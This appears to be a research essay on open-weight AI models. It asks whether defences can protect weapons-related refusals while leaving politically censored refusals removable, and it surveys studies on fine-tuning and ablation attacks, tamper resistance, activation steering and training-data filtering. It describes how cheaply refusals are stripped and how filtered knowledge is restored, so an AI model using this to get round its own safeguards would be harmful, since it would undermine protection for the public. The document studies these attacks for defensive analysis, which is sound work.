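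Added defences might behave differently. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppressed medical knowledge during their models' initial training, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make a model handle such text as well as an unprotected one. The amount rose from 0.39 million tokens (words or word fragments) for a model with 113 million weights to 2.09 million for one with 1.03 billion. Each token also takes more computation to process in a larger model. If that computation is proportional to model size, the attacker's total computation rose almost fiftyfold while the model grew ninefold.

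This is the most encouraging result for defenders, but it concerns suppressing knowledge, and a refusal leaves the knowledge in place. The suppression setting was also somewhat weaker for the largest model, so the comparison across sizes isn't exact. The 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01% of the text that Glarou and Jaggi originally used to train that model.

### The price of removal

A person who wants to remove a refusal pays in money and effort rather than in steps. For any one method of removal, the cost is roughly

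*n* · *p* + *d* + *s*,

where *n* is the number of training steps, *p* the price of each, *d* the cost of the data and *s* the cost of the skill. *T* is the lowest such total among all the methods that work.

Fine-tuning a model with about 7 billion weights for 10,000 steps costs roughly $200, or 2 cents a step, according to one published estimate. The estimate is for an attack on a model with filtered training data, which reportedly still resisted at the end, so $200 is the cost of an unsuccessful attempt. At the same rate, 500 steps would cost $10, and the 66 to 126 steps that defeated TAR would cost between $1.32 and $2.52. Casper and colleagues similarly suggest that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

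These prices cover one run with settings that work. An attacker who has to find those settings also pays for the failed runs. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each pairing. Trying that many would cost an attacker $400 at 500 steps per run, or $8,000 at 10,000 steps. Once someone publishes settings that work, the next attacker saves most of that money.

Removing refusals can also take very little data. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough to compromise a model's refusals through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. So few examples are enough because the training only has to stop the model from refusing questions it can already answer. Correcting a false account of 4 June takes more work, as Perplexity's 40,000 prompts suggest. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether difficulty in obtaining data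 can be a real obstacle.

As for skill, *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) identifies public tools that automate ablation as the easiest route for most people. When such a tool works, *s* is little more than the time needed to find and run it.

Much less is known about the largest models. An experiment cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights with less than $200 of computing, but that model had no defence against tampering. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) applied ablation to 24 models with up to a trillion weights, using about 600 GPU-hours (hours on one specialised chip), or an average of 25 per model.

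If the price of a step grows in proportion to the number of weights, a step on a trillion-weight model would cost about $2.86. An attack of 500 steps would cost about $1,400, and one of 10,000 steps about $28,600. The true price could be lower, because many very large models use only some of their weights for each word, or higher, because the attacker needs many linked chips. The number of steps is even more uncertain, because the defended models in TamperBench have only 8 billion weights and the largest model on which Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested SpecDef has only 20 billion.

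The price of such an attack also falls after the model is released. If computing becomes 1.4 times cheaper each year, an attack that costs $28,600 today will cost about $10,400 in three years, even if nobody invents a better method.

Present methods do almost nothing to stop someone with a few hundred dollars and some patience from removing a small model's refusals. An individual may well be unable to alter a trillion-weight model, but mostly because of the hardware required, which would be an obstacle even without any added defence.

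### Who would do the removing

In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the Chinese developer Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, distinguish four kinds of actor: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. They expect the largest models to be accessible mainly to well-resourced actors. But one such actor can publish an altered copy for everyone else, which weakens bans on both nerve agent recipes and discussion of 4 June.

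The two bans may still differ in who is willing to publish the altered copy. No one has measured this, so the argument here is inference. Perplexity released R1 1776 under its own name and got publicity for it. A company that advertised a model as free of nerve agent refusals could expect to lose customers, and perhaps to face lawsuits or a criminal investigation. A company that removes political refusals can therefore hire engineers, rent plenty of computing power and invite others to check its work. Someone who wants a model for weapons has to work quietly, usually with less money. If each refusal cost $100,000 to remove, the political one would probably be removed first.

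Removing safety refusals is currently cheap, however, and the fear of sanctions doesn't stop people from publishing models without them. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Publishers can offer a model that refuses nothing as a convenience for everybody, without mentioning weapons, and someone planning a poisoning can download it as easily as a novelist or hobbyist can. Sanctions would matter more if removal became expensive, since few hobbyists would spend $100,000 on a model they planned to give away. A hostile government could still pay that much, and it wouldn't need to publish the model.

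A company that removes political refusals could accidentally help the poisoner if its fine-tuning also weakened the safety refusals. It could test for this before publishing and repair any damage it found.

The comparison looks quite different in a country where it is a crime to possess a model with its political refusals removed. A foreign company can publish such a model openly, but a reader in that country takes a risk by downloading it. Let *q* be the chance that the police catch him and *F* the amount he would pay to avoid the punishment. The copy then costs him the price of the download plus *q* · *F*. In an invented example, a 1 per cent chance of a punishment he would pay $500,000 to avoid adds $5,000 to the cost of a free download. The rule could be locked in for him even though *T* is a few dollars and anyone abroad can get the altered model.

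A law against possessing a forbidden model would deter the historian more than the poisoner. Someone planning a chemical attack already risks a far longer sentence, so a possession charge adds little, whereas the historian may have committed no other offence. In this country the advantage of open publication largely disappears, and the threat of punishment protects the censor's rule better than it protects the ban on nerve agent recipes.

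Tamper resistance would also be more useful to this government than to one whose citizens can download what they like. A reader who owns a legal, censored model could remove its refusals at home, leaving no forbidden download for the police to trace. If that cut his risk of being caught to one in a thousand, the expected punishment would fall from $5,000 to $500. Refusals that withstood tampering would leave him only the riskier download. Present defences don't prevent tampering with models small enough to run at home, so the government would have to rely on its police.

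## What makes a refusal a safety refusal

A developer who wants to protect a model's refusal to give nerve agent recipes, but leave its political refusals easy to remove, has to decide which refusals belong in each group. Sorting them by purpose is difficult because nobody can observe a purpose directly, and an official who bans questions about 4 June 1989 may sincerely believe that the ban prevents bloodshed. Outsiders therefore need a test they can apply themselves.

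There are at least four candidates. A refusal counts as a safety refusal if:

1. somebody could use the answer to do serious harm to other people, and having the answer makes that harm substantially more likely (the severity test);
2. withholding the answer is compatible with internationally recognised human rights, including freedom of expression and access to information (the human-rights test);
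3. governments that otherwise disagree, such as those of China, Germany, Russia and the United States, all want models to withhold the answer (the agreement test);
4. the model refuses about as often when someone replaces the political identities in the request, such as the country and its government, with others (the masking test).

### What each test measures

The severity test combines how bad the harm is with how much the answer adds to it. Suppose that a fraction *a* of the people who ask want to do harm, that the answer raises their chance of success from *p*₀ to *p*₁, and that success would kill *D* people. Each answer then adds

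*a* · (*p*₁ − *p*₀) · *D*

expected deaths. To take invented figures, if one asker in a million is planning an attack, a recipe raises his chance of success by one percentage point, and the attack would kill 1,000 people, the model causes one expected death for every 100,000 answers. A recipe that he could easily find in a library adds almost nothing, however terrible the weapon.

The human-rights test applies the standard that Ball and Hackemann use to identify clear misuse of alignment. Human-rights law allows some limits on information. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, lets a state restrict expression if the restriction is provided for by law and is necessary to protect other people's rights, national security, public order, public health or morals. Most of the disagreement is about which restrictions are necessary.

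Agreement among governments resembles Naseh and colleagues' category of global censorship, except that their category depends on what developers do. The governments must be rivals, because close allies may agree only because they share the same politics.

In the masking test, let *r* be the share of requests that a model refuses and *r*_m the share it refuses after the identities change. The refusal passes if *r* is well above zero and *r* − *r*_m is close to zero. Unlike the other three tests, this one examines a trained model instead of a rule, so a developer cannot use it to write the protected list but can use it afterwards to check what the model has learned.

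### Five hard cases

In this table, "pass" means the test classifies the refusal as a safety refusal. The masking column gives expected results, since only an experiment on a particular model can determine the actual results.

| Refused request | Severity | Human rights | Agreement | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a nerve agent | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| How many people died in the Tiananmen crackdown | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
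| An article denying the Holocaust | Probably fail | Disputed | Fail | Depends on the model |
| How to avoid surveillance at a protest | Fail | Fail | Could pass | Depends on the model |
| Finding flaws in a piece of software | Depends on the software and the model | Usually pass | Partly | Pass |

Refusing to give the recipe for a nerve agent is clearly a safety refusal. An attack could kill thousands of people, and 193 states, including China, Russia and the United States, have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids them to make chemical weapons or help anyone else make them. The recipe is also the same in every country, so there is no political identity to mask. Only the recipe qualifies, though, because explaining how nerve agents affect the body or how doctors treat the victims gives a poisoner very little help. A protected list that covered the whole subject would include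 many refusals that fail the severity test, much as TAR's biosecurity data included ordinary cell biology.

Nobody can use the Tiananmen death toll as a weapon. Chinese officials said in 1989 that roughly 200 to 300 people had died, including soldiers, while outside estimates range from several hundred to several thousand. This uncertainty is a reason for a model to give the range and explain it. Masking is difficult in this case because an invented square has no death toll, so the tester has to substitute another real event.

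Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, paired questions about Chinese subjects with questions about counterparts elsewhere, such as Tiananmen with Kent State University, where American soldiers shot four students dead in 1970. He put 32 pairs, on eight subjects, to 46 models and got usable data from 38. Baidu's ERNIE and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B censored the Chinese version 74 percentage points more often than its counterpart. For 29 models, including Western ones such as GPT-5.4, Grok and Llama 4, the difference was at most 10 points. Amazon's Nova was the exception among American models, at 38 points, and Frank suspects its training data is the cause.

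Frank's first attempt used only eight pairs, and its results were badly wrong. The gap for the Chinese model Kimi K2 fell from 88 points with eight pairs to 9 with 32, and ERNIE had at first seemed to censor the Western events more. Applying the masking test to only a handful of questions will wrongly identify censorship in some models and miss it in others.

### Where the tests disagree

Germany and the United States agree about most things, but their laws treat Holocaust denial differently. Under Section 130 of the German Criminal Code, publicly denying the Nazi genocide in a manner suited to disturb the public peace carries up to five years in prison. In the United States, the First Amendment protects the same speech from the government, although a company may still decide that its model won't write it. Holocaust denial therefore clearly fails the agreement test, even though neither government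 denies that the Holocaust happened.

The human-rights test gives no clear result for this refusal. The United Nations committee that monitors the covenant accepted a French conviction for Holocaust denial in 1996, but in 2011 it wrote that laws penalising opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the covenant. International lawyers could therefore disagree about whether a developer should protect the refusal.

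On severity, one more denialist article adds little to what is already available, and it does harm mainly by persuading people. As for masking, a model that followed only the German provision on Nazi crimes would refuse to deny the Holocaust but might agree to deny another genocide. It would then fail, although nobody would seriously call its refusal a form of political control over Germans. (Since 2022 German law has also covered the denial of other genocides, under narrower conditions.)

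This case is uncomfortable because Germany's rule against denying the Holocaust and China's rule against discussing Tiananmen both restrict how people may describe a massacre. The German rule protects a true account, while the Chinese rule suppresses one. None of the four tests depends on whether the restricted content is true, and adding truth as a fifth test would not help with weapons, since a working nerve agent recipe is also true.

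Advice on avoiding surveillance at a protest is a harder case for the agreement test. Human-rights law protects both privacy and peaceful assembly, and civil liberties groups already publish this advice, so refusing to give it fails on rights and severity. But police in democracies and dictatorships alike want to identify people in crowds. The refusal would pass the agreement test if enough rival governments asked for it, because they share an interest in watching their own citizens.

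Masking may not catch this refusal either. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each request is set in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, with only the names of the cities and the government changed, for 216 prompts in all. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse the requests set in China. Their refusals for the foreign and invented settings were statistically equivalent, so the effect was specific to China and not a result of naming a place.

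That is strong evidence of political refusals, since nothing else in the requests changed, and it is better evidence than a comparison between countries' models. When Liu and colleagues compared Chinese and American models on harmful requests, the gap between the two groups was 18.4 points larger for political requests than for others. But about a quarter of all possible ways of labelling the eight models as Chinese or American gave a difference at least that large, and the difference vanished without two of the American models.

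However, a model that refused to help with protests anywhere would pass the masking test. Liu and colleagues found some of this breadth in Chinese-developed models, which refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government. A developer could defend such a rule as general caution about crowds, and the masking test alone would not disprove this.

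Finding flaws in software conflicts with the tests in another way. Refusing to do it rarely violates anyone's rights or masks anything political, so the refusal easily passes both of those tests. The severity of the harm depends on whose software it is and how good the model is. A weak model adds little to what a skilled attacker can already do, but a strong one might find a flaw in a hospital's systems that nobody else had noticed. The hospital needs the same help to repair the flaw, and safeguards on closed models obstructed this kind of defensive work when Hugging Face investigated the attack on its servers.

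Governments have agreed on part of this case in the United Nations convention on cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Under it, countries are to outlaw tools made for breaking into computers, with an exception for authorised testing. A model can't easily verify whether a user is authorised, so a refusal broad enough to stop every intruder also stops the testers the convention exempts.

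Of the five refusals, only the one about nerve agents passes all four tests. If a developer required all four, the list of protected refusals would be short and hard for a censor to exploit, but it would omit some software refusals that might prevent real damage. Requiring only one test, whichever it was, would protect some very doubtful refusals.

### How a censor can describe control as safety

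The severity calculation works just as well for a censor. Suppose that one reader in a million responds to an accurate account of 4 June by organising a demonstration, that the account raises the chance of a deadly riot by one percentage point, and that the riot would kill 1,000 people. That is again one expected death for every 100,000 answers. These figures are invented, as are those for the nerve agent, but a government can always claim secret evidence for its own.

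The two calculations differ in how the harm comes about. The recipe is a means of killing, whereas a history lesson leads to deaths only if other people decide to act on it and, in the case of 1989, if soldiers then shoot at them. The severity test therefore requires that somebody could *use* the answer to do harm, and a history lesson doesn't meet that condition however many deaths the censor predicts. But the condition also excludes propaganda that incites a massacre, which many people would like models to refuse. Dropping the condition to include such propaganda would let the censor again cite predicted deaths as a reason to refuse the history lesson.

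A government can similarly stretch the human-rights test's exceptions for national security and public order. Ball and Hackemann warn that a legal ban on "harmful content" can be stretched in the same way. China's technical standard already lists biological weapons and threats to the political system in the same catalogue of risks. A company that reports a 95 per cent pass rate on that catalogue can truthfully say it has met a national safety standard.

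Illegality is an especially weak basis for calling a refusal a safety refusal. A government that wants models to refuse a subject can make discussing it a crime. Refusing then protects users from prison, but only because the government has threatened them with it.

A censor can also pass the masking test by widening a ban, for example from Tiananmen to every occasion on which soldiers killed protesters, though this makes the model somewhat less useful. Or the censor can replace refusals with the official account, which leaves no refusals to compare. Frank found signs of the second method in Alibaba's Qwen family. On 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, Qwen3-8B refused a quarter of the time, while two Qwen3.5 models from 2026 refused none. The newer models' answers scored 5.00 on a five-point scale of agreement with the Communist Party's narrative, where 5 means pure propaganda, while answers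 to the matched Western questions scored about 1.

Another language model assigned those scores, and Frank warns that such judges are unreliable on fine political distinctions. But a grading error can't easily explain the difference between 5 and 1. A tester who only counted refusals would conclude that Qwen3.5 has no political censorship, so the masking test must also compare the content of the answers.

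### Whether models represent the difference

A model's activations may separate political refusals from safety refusals quite well even if people disagree about where the line is. If so, somebody should be able to remove one kind and leave the other. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus tried this on three Qwen models from Alibaba in *Refusal Steering* (2025). Their method adjusts a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. They measured political refusals on 340 prompts about Chinese politics and safety refusals on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests involving fraud, disinformation and various crimes.

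| Model | Political refusals before | Political refusals after | Harmful requests refused before | Harmful requests refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion weights | 92.35% | 23.82% | 99% | 99% |
| 4 billion weights, with reasoning | 81.47% | 34.71% | 98% | 78% |
| 4 billion weights, without reasoning | 89.12% | 32.65% | 99% | 55% |

Another language model judged the answers, and it counted evasions, omissions and official propaganda as refusals. The fall from 92.35 to 23.82 per cent is more impressive because it covers this soft censorship as well as outright refusals. The large model's mathematics scores hardly changed, but its score on a set of engineering questions fell from 76.88 to 67.70 per cent.

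In the large model, the best of eight versions of the method separated political refusals from safety refusals almost completely. With the other seven, the same model refused between 81 and 92 per cent of the harmful requests. The one success shows that separation is possible in this model, but someone who tried only one version would probably have weakened its safety refusals unintentionally. This matters for a company like Perplexity, which wants to remove political refusals and keep the rest.

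García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that a large model has room to represent different kinds of refusal separately, while a small one compresses them into similar representations. Frank's measurements don't fit this well. He compared the internal signals that go with politically sensitive prompts and with harmful prompts in five small models, which had between 3.8 and 9.4 billion weights. In four of them, the two signals were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity close to zero. In the fifth, GLM-4-9B from the Chinese company Zhipu, the similarity reached 0.93 with one set of political prompts but only 0.16 at the same depth in the model with a broader set.

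The two findings may be compatible. Frank compared sensitive prompts with ordinary ones, which captures whether a model recognises the subject, while García-Ferrero and colleagues compared prompts the model refused with prompts it answered, which captures whether it is about to refuse. A small model could recognise politics and crime as separate subjects but refuse both through the same mechanism. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for this. It reports distinct internal signals for 11 kinds of refusal, but changing any of them moved the model along the same scale, from refusing too little to refusing too much.

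Liu and colleagues also found that Chinese-developed models could distinguish political criticism from attempts to organise people when asked to classify them, yet refused some criticism that involved no organising. A model that can distinguish safety from politics might likewise not apply that distinction when refusing.

Political refusals can also be hard to separate from factual knowledge. When Frank suppressed the political signal in Qwen3-8B, the model stopped refusing but got the history wrong. Of 96 answers, 39 per cent described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen, and only 1 per cent were accurate. Three other models didn't confuse events, though their share of accurate answers rose only from 47 to 53 per cent on 32 questions. García-Ferrero and colleagues measured whether the models refused, not whether their answers were correct, so their 80-billion-parameter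 model might have made similar mistakes that the results wouldn't show.

### Signals of censorship inside a model

In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) found an internal signal of refusal in eight open-weight models from several companies. When they weakened it, the average probability of refusing a JailbreakBench request fell from 0.66–0.97, depending on the model, to 0.02–0.16. When they strengthened it, the models began to refuse harmless requests, and some refused nearly all of them. The signal is for refusal in general and doesn't distinguish a safety refusal from a political one.

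Cyberey and Evans found a second signal that partly distinguishes censorship from safety refusals in three smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. These models skipped their usual written reasoning 60 to 75 per cent of the time on 1,455 prompts that the Chinese government would probably object to, but at most 5 per cent of the time on harmful prompts. The researchers call this "thought suppression". The models also refused the politically sensitive prompts more often than the harmful ones. In the largest model, the refusal rates were 44 per cent and 26 per cent.

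When the researchers reversed thought suppression in one of the models, it explained why Tiananmen is a taboo subject in China. Its answer on Taiwan changed with the strength of the intervention, first repeating the Chinese government's position, then describing the dispute as complex, and finally calling Taiwan an independent nation. Anyone who removes political control this way still has to choose how strongly to intervene, and at least one of those choices makes the model take a side in the dispute.

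Both Chinese and American models can contain political signals. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes an internal feature in Qwen3-8B linked to the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B linked to American exceptionalism. Each feature strongly affected its own model's answers but had almost no effect on the other's. So a developer who wants to leave political behaviour unprotected can't assume that their own model has none.

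### Taking the politics out of the prompt

Researchers can also try to separate censorship from safety by removing the political content from prompts and seeing which refusals remain. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, assembled 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from posts that the social network X had removed or withheld in five countries, and half were questions about China adapted to other countries. They then reduced each prompt to its topics and asked seven models only whether they could answer questions about those topics.

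A refusal that persists after a request is reduced to its topics means nearly the opposite of one that persists after Liu and colleagues' change of names. Changing Beijing to Atlanta leaves any harm in the request intact, so a persistent refusal suggests that the model refused because of the harm. Reducing the request to its topics removes both the harm and the politics, so a model that still refuses is avoiding the subject itself, which Yadav and colleagues count as censorship.

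Refusals of truly harmful requests would also fall if the requests were reduced to their general topic. For example, a sensible model that refuses to give a nerve agent recipe will still say that it can help with "chemistry". A fall in refusals therefore doesn't show censorship, although the paper's introduction takes the opposite view.

Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, refused 32.5 per cent of the original prompts and 0.9 per cent of the reduced ones. A Llama model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs refused 25.8 per cent of the original prompts and 11.8 per cent of the reduced ones. The second model was more willing to answer explicit political questions but much more likely to refuse a whole topic. The two models are otherwise very similar, so DeepSeek's training probably caused the difference. This suggests that some avoidance of topics carries over when one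 model learns from another.

The smaller Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, had the highest apparent censorship rate, at 26.7 per cent, but the calculation leaves out the 87 per cent of its answers to the reduced prompts that were irrelevant or nonsensical. Outright refusals made up only 3.5 per cent of all its answers. This result is too weak to support the claim that the model actively applies a censorship policy.

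Yadav and colleagues also erased the concept of politics from the activations of two small models, without changing the prompts. Llama 3.1's refusal rate fell from 63.1 to 14.9 per cent, and that of OLMo, a 7-billion-weight model, fell from 21.0 to 9.4. If the erasure removed only politics, most of Llama's refusals depended on the political setting and not on harm. But it may have removed more. LlamaGuard 3, a model that screens requests for safety, stopped producing usable output after the same treatment, and a damaged model may refuse less because it works less well.

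### What separability proves

The result for the 80-billion-weight Qwen model shows that political refusals and refusals of harmful requests can be separated, so a developer could plausibly defend only one kind. The developer would put weapons requests in the protected list, leave political questions out, and attack both kinds of refusal before release. If the cost *T* of removing the weapons refusals had risen a hundredfold and the cost for the political ones had stayed the same, the protection would be selective.

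None of these studies tried that. Their methods changed activations in finished models, whereas tamper-resistant training changes the weights in advance, and its effects may spread beyond its training examples. RepNoise protected against whole categories of harm that its examples left out. This spread is useful when the missing category is violent crime, but it could also make political refusals harder to remove, even if the developer never intended that. Small models seem especially risky if they do use a single mechanism for refusing, and they are also the models most people can run at home.

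A censor can make the same selection in reverse, protecting the refusal to discuss 4 June and leaving the weapons refusals as weak as before. An experiment by García-Ferrero and colleagues is some evidence of this. They used the signal from their large Qwen model to add refusals instead of removing them, and tested it on questions about world politics, such as whether Britain's National Health Service is collapsing. The refusal rate rose from 25 per cent to nearly 50 with minimal effect on general questions, and to as much as 72 per cent with a modest effect on them.

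When the researchers tried to make the model refuse every political question, it also refused most general ones and became largely unusable. Even in the model where political refusals were easiest to separate from general ones, the separation had limits. A censor who accepted a 72 per cent refusal rate on political questions would still have a model that seemed normal to anybody who didn't ask about politics. The researchers present this as useful for applications that should avoid political discussion, such as a customer-service assistant, which is a fair example of an innocent purpose. Removing the adjustment would remove the added refusals, so they are far from locked in, but they show that whoever has the method can choose which subject the model refuses.

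Cyberey and Evans say their technique works regardless of the censorship's purpose, and expect that both a dissident and a criminal could use it. They think whether a restriction counts as safety or censorship depends on the observer's values. That goes too far for the clearest cases, since a nerve agent kills people whatever the observer thinks, but it fairly describes the difficulty with Holocaust denial or protest advice.

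### The line in the researchers' own data

The data already separated political from harmful refusals before anyone measured an activation. García-Ferrero and colleagues considered it a reasonable target for a model to refuse 30 to 40 per cent of their 340 political prompts, or roughly 100 to 135, because some could count as harmful for inciting insurrection or involving "activities that carry severe legal consequences".

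In the researchers' best result, the model refused 81 prompts (23.82 per cent), at least 20 fewer than they estimated deserved refusal. Yet they describe the political refusals as fully removed and safety as preserved. JailbreakBench couldn't detect the loss, because the prompts about insurrection were in the political set. Whether answering those prompts was a safety failure or a success against censorship depends on one's view of insurrection in China, and the phrase "severe legal consequences" makes that judgement depend largely on Chinese law.

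Someone also had to decide which requests count as harmful. According to Cyberey and Evans, the harmful requests in JailbreakBench follow OpenAI's usage policies. The political prompts come largely from a public collection that its makers started by hand and extended with a language model, choosing questions they thought Chinese models would censor. Cyberey and Evans also used this collection, as did Yadav and colleagues for half of their prompts, so a mistake in it could affect all three studies.

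The large Qwen model therefore separated one group's list of questions that China censors from another list based on an American company's rules. For most entries, that distinction is close enough to the one between politics and safety. But a regulator who moved the 340 questions about Chinese politics into the harmful list could run the same tests on the unaltered model and report its 92 per cent refusal rate as a safety score.

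## Removing knowledge instead of defending refusals

A regulator can add questions about 4 June to a list of harmful requests, but this doesn't change how much people have written about the event. Books, newspapers and encyclopaedias in many languages describe the killings, whereas detailed accounts of how to make a nerve agent are rare. A safeguard that relies on information being rare might therefore protect a ban on nerve agent recipes better than it protects a censor's rule. The best candidate for such a safeguard is to keep dangerous expertise out of the training data, so that a model has little to reveal even after somebody removes its refusals. TAR was also better at keeping knowledge removed than at keeping refusals in place, but it was applied to models that had already learned the material.

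### Training a model without the dangerous text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents related to biological weapons. A training collection has hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so they began with a filter that needed little computing power. They used another language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the forbidden subjects, then searched the whole collection for those terms. About 92 per cent of the documents contained too few of them to need further checks.

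The other 8 per cent included a lot of harmless biology. To avoid discarding it, O'Brien and colleagues trained a small classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents to judge what each text was really about. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training the model.

They compared two versions of the filter. The strong filter deleted every document that the list of terms caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent in a final stage with higher-quality text. The weak filter used the classifier in the final stage and deleted 4.96 per cent of the documents there. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones saw some of the remaining text more than once.

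O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models had learned with WMDP's multiple-choice biosecurity questions, but always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of them right. The researchers therefore dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a separate test that hid the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not fall, though the researchers warn that deleting so much text could have effects that standard tests don't detect.

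The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text related to the forbidden subjects, over ten times as much as models with defences added after training could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid representation rerouting, the defence that redirects a model's internal representations of harmful text. A law firm could therefore fine-tune a filtered model on its contracts without accidentally weakening the safeguard.

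These models were weak by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered version answered half of the standard WMDP biology questions correctly, and they never trained any of the models to hold a conversation. The experiment shows that a filtered model is slow to learn facts that a mediocre unfiltered model knows, but not that a capable filtered model would be unable to help make a weapon.

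The filtered models could also use forbidden information when somebody supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well with the relevant abstract in the prompt. Adding representation rerouting made the models much worse at this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

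### The argument from rarity

If filtering works this way, there is an argument that it favours safety over censorship:

1. A model cannot reveal expertise that it hasn't learned, can't work out and doesn't receive from the user.
2. Weapons expertise sits in relatively few documents, so a developer can leave it out without spoiling the model.
3. Putting it back takes a large amount of specialised text, which is expensive to collect.
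4. People mention a major political event in so many places that a censor can hardly filter it out.
5. If a censor succeeds anyway, a few sentences restore the main facts.
6. Therefore, filtering raises costs far more for somebody who wants a weapon than for somebody who wants to know about the event.

The argument doesn't require developers to have good intentions. A censor could run the same filter but would get less out of it, which isn't true of tamper-resistant refusals. But each premise has problems.

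### Whether ignorance lasts in larger models

A large model may be able to infer what its developer removed from the training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied how the effect of filtering changes with model size, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared deleting whole documents with deleting only the medical words and phrases inside them.

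Both methods worked better as the models grew. The largest model trained on the more finely filtered data predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the figure was about 1/30. The models trained on the more finely filtered data answered health questions mostly with nonsense, such as that bone cysts are a type of bacteria, but their scores in subjects outside biology and medicine stayed about the same.

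However, the larger models also relearned medicine with less fine-tuning relative to their original training. Rathi and Radford suspect that the trend could reverse at some size, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from examples in a user's prompt. They point out that GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English documents in 2019, picked up basic French from scattered phrases. The encouraging trend comes from models hundreds of times smaller than the largest open ones, and nobody has published a test of filtering on a model near that size.

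Later work also makes the 10,000-step result look less secure. When Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical documents without their additional suppression, a model with about a billion weights caught up with an unfiltered one after roughly 100,000 tokens of medical text, about the length of a novel. The smallest model needed about 130,000. They measured how well a model predicts medical prose, which is probably easier to recover than the ability to answer expert questions, so this doesn't contradict the result of O'Brien and colleagues. But it does mean that we can't generalize from one test in which filtering withstood 300 million tokens to filtering as a whole.

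Rosati, Carbo and colleagues retested the Deep Ignorance models and found conditions in which the filtered model's advantage vanished or reversed. They ran only three short attacks in each condition, so the result needs confirmation at the full 10,000 steps. If it holds, much of the protection may have come from something other than missing information.

### Whether weapons expertise is easy to leave out

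The strong filter removed about one document in twelve to get rid of one subject, and scores on ordinary tests of ability barely fell. This supports the claim that developers can filter training data without losing much general ability. The losses are mostly in neighbouring subjects. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering out medicine slightly weakened biology, and Glarou and Jaggi's suppression had the same side effect. A company that sells a general assistant might accept this, but a hospital or a vaccine laboratory would notice the difference.

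Rathi and Radford point out that filtering is hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses. A company with a closed model could offer a filtered version to the public and a complete one to approved biologists, but a developer who publishes the weights gives everyone the same model.

Developers also have commercial reasons to filter lightly. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models with enough training tolerate low-quality text and even benefit from it. The paper is about quality, not safety, but a company short of training data will be less willing to discard any of it. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none gave precise details. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does specify that Beam's developers removed sexual content and unnecessary personal data before training,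 and it lists filtering aimed at "individual harms" as future work.

### What it costs to put the expertise back

Fine-tuning a model for 10,000 steps takes about $200 of computing, which is too little to deter an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think the data may be the main obstacle. The WMDP questions and accompanying texts cost over $200,000 to produce, and a good dataset for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars. If the data costs $20,000, computing is about 1 per cent of the total cost, so cheaper chips hardly help the attacker. Refusals lack this protection because a handful of examples is enough to remove them.

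This is the strongest part of the argument, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how good the data has to be. Whoever assembles the data first bears the cost, and if they share it, everyone else gets it for almost nothing. A hostile government with its own chemists could easily pay for the data but would gain little from the model.

An attacker can also skip the fine-tuning and paste technical documents into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the documents could simply read them. That is true of an expert, but a novice might still want a model to explain a difficult paper or work out why a step had failed. A filtered model that understands text well could do some of this, because filtering removes its expertise in the subject but leaves most of its ability to explain things.

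### Whether a censor can erase a famous event

At the same error rate, a filter lets through more documents on a common subject than on a rare one. Suppose, using invented totals, that 1,000 documents teach a weapons technique and a million mention the killings of 4 June 1989. A filter that misses 1 per cent would let through 10 documents on the weapons technique and 10,000 on the killings, many of which would state the main facts in full. To let through only 10, the censor would have to miss just one document in 100,000.

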